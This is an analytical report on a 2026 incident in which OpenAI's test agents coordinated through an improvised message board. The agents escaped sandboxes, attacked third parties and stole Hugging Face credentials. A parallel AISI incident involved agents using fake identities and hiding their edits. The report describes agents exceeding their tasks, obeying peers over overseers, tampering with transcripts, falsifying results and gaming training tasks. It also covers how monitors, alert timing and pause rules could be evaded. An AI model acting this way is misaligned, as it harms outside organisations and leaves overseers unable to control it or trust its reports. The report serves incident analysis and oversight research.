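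Most of the agents don't seem to have been following orders. Of the 100 that joined at the busiest time, METR linked 25 to a direct assignment or an agreed division of work, 21 to a desire to help peers, 44 to general exploration and 66 to an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. These labels are rough and overlap. The agents could see on the board that a technique worked and that others were using it, which may have been enough to make them join.

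Agents could also use other agents' behaviour as an excuse. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The two reasons it gave, the lack of a legitimate way to complete the task and the example set by others, explain much of why agents joined in.

METR describes one agent that declined to take part. It saw that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload harmful datasets, judged this malicious and decided to stay away. Its refusal shows that the setting did not force every agent to make the same choice. But the agent did not voice its objection, so it could not change what the others did.

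On another occasion, a public objection did stop a plan. An agent had found access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to see it. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. Agent 38148c objected even though its own discoveries had opened the way into Hugging Face.

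No agent is known to have told a human what was going on. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six genuine examples. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group causing the problem as the proper authority to deal with it.

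### What training contributed

OpenAI has concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its main explanation for the cooperation is that training with the official collaboration tool rewarded agents for working together, and OpenAI believes that some models kept doing so when the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI gives a made-up but representative example in which an agent hides a message in a web address on a shared page, offering the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another.

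OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training may have rewarded useful exchanges, or the agents may have had more worth sharing as they became more capable. The rise in a single training run is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

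The internal model's training for persistence probably explains why so many agents reached the package store. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more power over the computer than the task required, and was rewarded for using that power to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during the model's training. Persistence does not explain the cooperation, though, because a persistent agent could have kept everything it found to itself.

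The agents' generosity is important evidence about how they came to act together. METR looked for signs of free-riding, such as agents urging others to do general work while concentrating on their own tasks, and noticed none. Explicit trades were also very rare. Self-interest can explain some of the sharing, since an agent that improves a common tool may benefit from it later, but it can't explain experiments whose results would reach the board only after the agent's run had ended. One agent noted that such an experiment would help others but not itself, and decided, "Still add." Either training for collaboration or a broader habit of being helpful could produce that attitude.

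METR also suggests that agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. Developers train models to do what they are asked, and a helper launched through the official tool is supposed to accept work from another agent. An assignment on the board looks much the same, but nobody had authorised the sender to give it. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective supports this explanation. It is probably not the full explanation, because many agents joined the attack without a detected assignment, and some hesitated, refused or used a veto. OpenAI seems to think the problem is real, since it plans to train and test models to resist harmful messages that arrive through unverified channels.

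The most likely account combines these explanations. Impossible tasks and persistence brought agents to the store, and a supposed common scorer gave them something worth working on together. Training for collaboration is the best candidate for why they hesitated so little, since it could have taught them to share discoveries and accept work from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the incident does not contradict this. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models in general to use the collaboration tool, so Sol had probably learned similar habits.

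An agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate for the same model could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. The test measured break-ins, so it does not show whether agents under those instructions would also stop cooperating through improvised channels.

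METR could not test any of these explanations directly. It had no access to the internal model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts record the reasons agents wrote down, but they can't show what the same agents would have done without those reasons. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the population with one condition changed, for instance by giving agents only solvable tasks, marking messages on the board as coming from unauthorised senders, or using a version of the model that had never trained with the collaboration tool. OpenAI could try this with models other than the one it has locked away.

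## What experiments, markets and other incidents show about groups of agents

The July attack depended on OpenAI's package store, its training methods and a test full of unsolved tasks, but a second incident that month makes it less likely that the attack was peculiar to one company. The second incident happened at a different organisation and mostly involved another developer's model, and there too an agent left messages inviting others to work with it.

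### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs using seven models. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

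In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

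One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and other material it had left there, and later agents found and used them. The messages resemble the notes in OpenAI's package store, but they were on another company's public website, so AISI could not remove them by cleaning its own systems and had to work with GitHub.

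The messages also make it harder to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Mythos 5 powered 43 of the runs. If each run used one model, 9 of those 43 (21 per cent) contained unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But one agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents reused what it had left, so the nine runs are not independent evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves.

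Conditions were similar to those at OpenAI. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior. AISI had given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to escape a sandbox to get it. AISI is unsure when, or whether, its agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

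AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting since 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to follow this test while it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

The two incidents together suggest that improvised communication does not depend on one developer's training. Both happened during difficult cybersecurity tests with safeguards turned off, so they do not show that such communication is common in ordinary use.

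### Three ways a group can fail

OpenAI and AISI each launched all the agents in their own tests, so each could read the transcripts and end the runs. Agents that work for different people and companies can also affect one another, and then nobody can read all the transcripts or stop all the agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Conflict occurs when agents' goals differ but partly overlap, and at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate and people do not want them to.

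Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two driving models. They trained one on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each trained model had learned a sensible rule, and testing it among drivers who followed the same conventions would have revealed few problems.

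Their example of conflict is a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more than its share, but all lose if the resource collapses. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource going only 54 per cent of the time.

Possible evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors. Such algorithms can learn that high prices are profitable as long as the rival's algorithm also keeps its prices high. They can learn this without exchanging messages or being instructed by their owners to collude. Collusion would produce such a rise in margins, but the rise doesn't prove that collusion happened.

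The July incident fits best under collusion, even though OpenAI's agents were not competitors. The word usually refers to competitors that secretly work together, but Hammond and colleagues also apply it to agents with compatible interests that cooperate in ways people do not want. The classification matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, whereas more capable agents may be better at colluding.

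Collusion is also hard to police. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion in simulated markets, notes, following Idowu and colleagues, that it is difficult to work out which agent is responsible and to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation. OpenAI had both problems in July, when messages on the improvised board often looked much like the cooperation it trains for.

### How conventions form and change

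The driving models already had incompatible habits when they began interacting. Agents can also develop a shared habit that none of them had at the start, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in an experiment reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the researchers picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including what its partners had chosen. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and gave them nothing extra if the whole group agreed. They ran the game with four models (three versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet)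 and repeated it 20 to 40 times for each.

The groups settled on a single letter anyway. Three of the models did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups favoured some over others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, and chance could explain the small difference from half. After one round, an agent that had matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had not nearly always switched.

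The bias appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed with both letters. Those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This helped to raise M's overall share to 56 per cent. Agents that chose M were then more likely to find a match and keep choosing it, so a slight bias in how agents responded to their past rounds grew into a preference of the whole group.

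The researchers then tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure came from Llama 3 groups of 48, where it amounts to one such agent. The Llama 3 agents had shorter memories than the others, so the models are not exactly comparable. A similar experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25 per cent.

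Critics objected that the models could have produced the same results by repeating patterns in their training data, which includes published work on games like this one. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the critics had overlooked two results: groups developed preferences that individual agents lacked, and small minorities could overturn a convention. The objection matters most for whether the findings extend to situations not covered in the models' training data. It matters less for the safety of an agent already in use, because that agent has the same training data whatever the source of its behaviour.

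*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that nobody can predict group dynamics from safety tests of single agents. The letter game supports a weaker version of this claim. The researchers traced the bias by examining how one agent responded to particular histories, so single-agent testing can find a bias like this if the testers know which histories to try. With two letters and two past rounds, there are only a handful of histories, but agents doing real work have far too many for anyone to try them all.

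### Moltbook and the question of autonomy

The letter game used small groups and models that are now more than two years old. A far larger population appeared in late January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a site resembling the discussion forum Reddit, except that only agents can post, though people can watch. The agents belong to many owners and also work for them as assistants or programmers.

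Moltbook's home page has listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. These figures exaggerate the number of agents that can affect one another. Even if each post came from a different agent, about 1.3 million agents would never have posted.

It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop, which is true of the site's design, but an owner can still tell an agent what to post, and agents do not have to link their accounts to an owner. Early on, a mock religion called "Crustafarianism" spread among the agents and drew a lot of attention. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records alone how much of this came from people's prompts.

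Researchers also disagree about whether the agents were socialising. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of them for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. *Form Without Function* (2026), by contrast, found that votes carried little information, agents rarely argued and communities did not keep to their subjects. Both could be right, since a community can share a style of posting without sharing a topic, and both found little reciprocity between agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the activity is a superficial imitation of human behaviour or a different kind of social life.

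The most useful finding for questions of control comes from *Form Without Function*, which reports that hard limits on what agents could do changed their behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. So even when a population of agents has a great many owners, whoever runs the platform can change what happens on it, but cannot stop the agents from working elsewhere.

Moltbook also shows that large numbers of agents are not enough to produce organised action. None of these studies describes anything among the millions of agents there that is comparable to the attack by OpenAI's agents. *Form Without Function* limits its conclusions to agents without genuine goals or lasting memory, whereas OpenAI's agents had a common obstacle and used the message board as their memory.

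### Abilities that belong to the group

A group of agents with a common goal may be able to do things that none of its members can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that safety research has paid too little attention to this. Most of it assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will arrive as a single model. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents.

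Their argument starts from the fact that individual agents have different skills and tools. To produce a financial report, one agent could search for news, a second could extract figures from company filings and a third could analyse them, while a fourth divides up the work and writes the summary. Businesses have a reason to build such groups, because using the most capable model for every small task is expensive. Shared communication standards then make it easy for agents to find others with the skills they lack. As these connections multiply, the group could become generally capable without anyone designing it to be.

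If this is right, testing each model before release is not enough, because every member could pass while the group had a dangerous ability. The group might also gain that ability at no clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups routinely solve but their members cannot solve alone. They also warn that central oversight may be impossible when many agents contribute to a result and it is hard to trace who did what.

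The economic part of the argument is the easiest to doubt, because if one model becomes cheap and good at nearly everything, there is less reason to assemble specialists. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper. That saving would have to outweigh the trouble of coordinating them.

The July incident supports only part of the theory. The agents achieved more together than they could have alone, evidently without being a patchwork. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, so they gained mainly by pooling discoveries and attempts, and much less by combining different skills.

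Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should deal with one another inside controlled markets, with verified identities, permanent records and automatic pauses. They suggest that a group might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can observe transactions between agents more easily than a model's internal processing. But they acknowledge that a market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and that every connection that allows this is also a possible way out. OpenAI's package store was such a connection. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds that agent economies may arise spontaneously, in which case the controls might not be in place when needed.

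### The Flash Crash and its five-second pause

The idea of an automatic pause comes from financial exchanges, where automated traders with different owners have interacted for years. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same day. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

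Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The fund used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. There were too few other buyers, so they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Together, the fund's program and the traders' programs drove the price down by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, although none of them was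 malfunctioning.

More than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts were active in the E-Mini market around the time of the crash, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's systems automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. CME was judging its own safeguard, but the regulators also thought the pause had worked.

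The pause applied to only one contract on one exchange, and the market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered. The pause ended the spiral, but the fund's program, which had helped to start it, kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. while prices rose.

Other pauses made things worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop after a sharp fall in prices, and when these systems stopped at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers. Many trades went through at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. According to MarketWatch's summary, the regulators concluded that many firms withdrawing together can cause a crisis, even though one firm's withdrawal may do little harm. Switching off a large group of AI agents could cause similar problems if businesses come to depend on them, because the agents' useful work would stop too.

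In other respects, the comparison with AI agents does not hold. All E-Mini traders had to go through the exchange, so it could stop all trading in the E-Mini at once. Agents have no single place they must go through. OpenAI's agents had the package store, an outside sandbox and the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face, so pausing one would have left them the others.

The exchange also had a warning sign that was easy to measure, a price falling too far too quickly. No single measurement is enough to detect that a group of agents is starting to misbehave, and agents may learn to avoid whatever limit people choose, which the fund's program in 2010 could not do. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below fixed thresholds, so they recommend hidden triggers that change over time.

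Even a well-timed pause would probably achieve less with agents. It worked in 2010 because some traders wanted to buy at the lower price and needed only a few seconds to come forward. A group of agents pursuing the same goal may have no members with a reason to oppose that goal, so the group could resume when the pause ended. Exchanges also undid some of the damage afterwards by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the copying of a password or a private file.

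## The case that monitoring would have stopped it

A pause in July would have had to come before the agents got into Hugging Face, because nobody can take back a copied password. OpenAI claims that if the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August had been running during the incident, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, giving staff the chance to pause in time.

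OpenAI already had monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, in which capable models had tools and could reach sensitive systems or networks. A sandboxed test with no internet connection presumably looked safer. OpenAI was therefore relying on the sandboxes alone to contain the agents, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning when the sandboxes failed.

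OpenAI claims only that the monitor would have sent a page in time, not that staff would have acted on it. The case that monitoring would have prevented the loss of control is therefore much stronger if it includes the response rules OpenAI has adopted since July as well as the monitor.

### From suspicious reasoning to a pause

Semafor compares the volume of transcripts the outside investigators received to about 10,000 novels, and those came from only a small part of one series of tests. OpenAI therefore runs a light check on everything and examines only the suspicious parts closely, much as an airport X-rays every bag but opens only a few.

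OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stages. In the first, activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a classifier detects a possible problem, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. They check the agent's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

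The name "chain-of-thought monitoring" is slightly misleading, because the first stage does not depend on what the model writes down. This could be an advantage if a model leaves something important out of its reasoning, but OpenAI has not published results showing how well the classifiers work in that case.

The next step is to grade the case. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system issues its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. Under the pause rule OpenAI adopted after the incident, the teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm.

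This rule matters at least as much as the detectors, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. It would have applied to the on-call staff who received a genuine alert in June and let the tests continue. People still make the decision, but OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

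The 30-minute alert target is counted from when the system detects an action, which may be some time after the agent took it. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI GPT-5.4 monitors AI agents misalignment*. If "completion" means the end of the agent's run, that could be far too late for an agent that works for days. Detectors that run on every token should shorten the delay considerably.

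All this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the inference (running a model) that OpenAI monitors. The company now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which would presumably have included the internal model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company has not disclosed what share of its total computing this requirement covers.

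### How much time an alert would have left

According to OpenAI's record, agents wrote the first message on the board in the rebuilt store at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Hugging Face's computers first disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, 60 hours and 37 minutes later. METR dates the start of the main board to 23:00 on 8 July, which would make the gap nearly 54 hours.

The first message is only one of the events that could have set off an alert. The table uses OpenAI's times to show how long before the first disclosure each one happened.

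| Event that could have triggered an alert (UTC) | Time left | What agents had outside OpenAI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06: an agent reaches a public website | 76 h 32 min | Access to the web |
| 8 July, 16:01: first message on the new board | 60 h 37 min | Access to the web |
| 9 July, 08:30: agents run code in a Modal customer's sandbox | 44 h 8 min | A foothold on an outside computer |
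| 9 July, 18:59: agents upload material using a stranger's storage account | 33 h 39 min | The foothold and a place to store files |
| 10 July, 09:41: an agent posts Hugging Face credentials | 18 h 57 min | 14 working credentials as well |
| 11 July, 04:35: an agent uploads the harmful dataset file | 3 min | A working attack |

If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, a pause would have come an hour after the monitor detected the activity. A pause on the evening of 8 July would have come before every break-in at an outside company that OpenAI records for that month. A pause on the evening of 9 July would have been too late for Modal's customer and the owner of the storage account, but not for Hugging Face.

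Even an alert about the posted credentials would have left staff most of a day to end the runs and ask Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. They would have needed to do both, because later agents could still have found the credentials in a public dataset and on the board.

An alert about the harmful upload would almost certainly have failed to stop the attack. Production credentials appeared on the board 29 minutes after the upload, so even an alert that met OpenAI's target for paging staff could have arrived after the credentials did. A system that relies on paging people can prevent an attack only if it detects the preparations.

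Staff might not have met the targets. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after OpenAI's security tool raised the alert that exposed the incident. But an equally slow response to the posted credentials would still have left more than 13 hours. AISI, which was running a far smaller test, ended all its runs within an hour of its alert later that month. If a monitor had raised the alarm before 11 July, slow reactions alone would probably not have made monitoring fail.

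These times also show that OpenAI's claim is either cautious or vague. An alert more than a day before the first disclosure could have come as late as 04:37 on 10 July, over 36 hours after the first board message. If "breached" refers instead to the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's computers, at 16:07 on 11 July, even an alert triggered by the posting of the credentials would have been early enough to fit the claim. OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the alert, or when. The timing may not have mattered for Hugging Face, but it would have determined whether Modal's customer could be warned in time.

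### Why a monitor had a good chance of noticing

The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. In a passage that OpenAI has published, one of them reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." An automated monitor reading that passage could easily have flagged it as a problem.

Agents that refused to take part also described the attack in their reasoning. One wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." No agent is known to have reported the attack to a human, but a monitor would have read such reasoning anyway, and the refusals would have been as useful a warning as other agents' misconduct.

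The agents reasoned openly even though they had a motive to hide their reasoning. METR found that at least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, and METR thinks the true share is higher. Yet they focused on the record of their actions and didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or punishing models during training for what they write in their reasoning, so METR suggests the models may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading it.

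The number of agents would have helped the monitor too. Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had used it. Suppose that a poor monitor had only a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of them. If the chances were independent, the probability of flagging at least one would be

1 − 0.95^53 ≈ 0.93

If the monitor has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each agent, the probability that it catches at least one exceeds 99 per cent. A large population makes it likely that some agent will do something rare, and for the same reason makes it likely that a monitor covering every agent will catch one of them. Assuming independence is too generous, since agents built on one model reason in similar ways and a monitor that misunderstands one may misunderstand them all. Still, the monitor didn't need to be very good, as long as it found one clear case and someone followed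 it up.

### Evidence from OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI also tested a different safeguard, called auto-review, on records of the incident. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, auto-review has a second model check any action that needs special permission before the computer carries it out. The second model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

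A monitor that catches most dangerous actions is more reliable as an alarm than as a barrier. Suppose auto-review catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and an agent attempts 20 of them. If each attempt were independent, auto-review would almost certainly catch at least one, but the probability that it would let at least one through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The internal model's training had made it unusually persistent, so it would probably have kept trying. The result is therefore good evidence that something would have raised an alarm, but much weaker evidence that blocking individual actions would have been enough.

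Auto-review also might not have examined the first messages, because agents could write to the board using only the permissions they needed to install packages. It could have been most useful during the break-ins, when paging staff would have been too slow. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how it chose them.

OpenAI also found that the cyber filters it had turned off for the tests would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe. This adds almost nothing to the case, because ExploitGym's tasks require agents to break into software, and a filter against hacking would flag honest attempts as well as dishonest ones.

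Break-ins fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says this setup was ChatGPT's in one account and Codex's in the other. Either way, the result suggests that OpenAI could have made the agents less inclined to attack, which would also have left a monitor with fewer cases to examine. It does not show that a monitor would have caught the remaining attacks.

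### What hindsight does to the claim

OpenAI tested its monitor on an incident that it had already studied in detail. For its reviews of past runs, the company specifically improved the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it flags) for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. This was a reasonable way to learn from the incident, but the monitor is likely to do better on that incident than on a new one. OpenAI's claim is about the August version of the monitor, so it does not establish what the July version would have done if someone had switched it on.

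The same problem affects the grading of alerts. OpenAI is still drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Before July, a monitor might have detected an agent putting a message in a folder's name and graded it as a curiosity. An agent reaching the public internet from a sealed sandbox is easier to grade, and this happened 16 hours before the first message on the new board. If any early event would have produced a severe alert without hindsight, it was probably this one.

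OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters as much as recall. A monitor that flagged every run would also have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but staff would soon have switched it off. If a monitor raised a severe alert by mistake in one run out of 1,000, a series of 20,000 runs would produce 20 false pages, each with a 30-minute deadline. Mistakes are especially likely in a test like ExploitGym, where agents following their instructions look like attackers. Staff who had dismissed several false pages on 8 July might have dismissed the real one too.

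Agents were using the first message board during training in May and June, and OpenAI says it was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs before the incident. It found the growth in cheating and serious unauthorised communication by reviewing one of the internal model's training runs afterwards, but does not say whether that run was monitored at the time. If it was, either the monitor failed to detect the behaviour or nobody acted on what it detected, and OpenAI's claim would look much weaker. Otherwise, the episode is another example of poor coverage and does not undermine the claim.

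### Whether the monitor would have read the truth

Applying a monitor to old transcripts assumes that the agents would have written the same things with the monitor running. They worked hard to deceive a transcript check they only imagined, so they might have adapted to a real one if they had learned of it. Such adaptation probably would not have changed the first day or two. The agents had no obvious way of knowing whether a monitor was on, and they did not disguise their reasoning even while planning to deceive a reader of their transcripts.

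More generally, a chain of thought may not reflect what a model is trying to do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found such mismatches. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. The July agents' reasoning revealed their misconduct, which supports him in their case, but a future model that reasons less openly could evade the same monitor.

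The record of the agents' actions is less reliable than their reasoning. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. But METR found false results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither report explains the difference. This probably matters little for July, because the falsified results METR found were small tests, and an agent had to take visible steps to set them up.

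An AI investigator may also misjudge an accurate record. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes an example from a footnote in METR's report. One of the July agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as something harmless. The AI agent METR had assigned to read the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either AI reader was lying.

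Those readers were general-purpose models helping with an investigation, and a monitor trained to look for misconduct should do better. The example still shows how a case could pass through every stage of OpenAI's system and receive too low a grade. The agents constantly gave each other permission, and an investigator that treated that permission as valid might have concluded that no agent had broken a rule.

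### What outsiders have been able to check

No outside body has confirmed OpenAI's claim. METR had agreed not to assess the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI does not say that this claim was among them.

Several readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to the terms of METR's investigation. One complained that the team was too small, the period too short and the list of questions too narrow. The same reader objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the attack. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and decline to invite METR back. That reader praised the investigators' work and wanted AI companies to accept the kind of access that American transport-safety investigators have after a crash.

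The complaint about editing is weak here, because METR says its report marks any important removals. The narrow scope is a more serious problem for the claim about monitoring. Even with complete freedom to publish, METR could not have reported on a monitor it was not allowed to assess.

A little evidence comes from monitors that worked without hindsight. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor covered more than 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic and caught every problem that employees had independently reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report problems that are easy to notice, so it is weaker evidence that monitors catch misconduct that is hard to see.

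A second case is closer to what OpenAI says would have happened in July. In a post published that month, OpenAI describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the usual tests had not revealed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring. So OpenAI has at least once noticed a problem with a capable model and paused it in response. OpenAI attributes this partly to the small scale of the deployment, whereas the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents.

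OpenAI has also acted as though it believes its own claim. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to extend its monitoring, and accepted the extra use of computing power. This shows that the company considers better coverage very valuable, but not that the monitor would have raised an alert on 8 July.

OpenAI could settle much of this with records it already holds. It could run the July version of the monitor on a random sample of ExploitGym runs, including those of agents that never found the board, and publish when the first severe alert came and how many false alarms preceded it. AISI's transcripts would be a fairer test of the later, improved version, provided OpenAI had not used them to improve it.

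## The case that containment and response failed

If OpenAI's new monitor had paged staff on 8 July, that would have been at least their fourth sign of trouble. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board. In June, staff traced a security alert to the board, and in early July they found that agents had taken over the package store. The agents kept working after the first two discoveries, and the cybersecurity tests resumed two days after the third.

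Critics argue that OpenAI had enough information to prevent the attack and failed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Others, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think OpenAI shouldn't have needed a warning, because the agents should never have been able to reach anything that mattered. "You're building the AI," Hobbhahn says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. "You have to be able to contain it."

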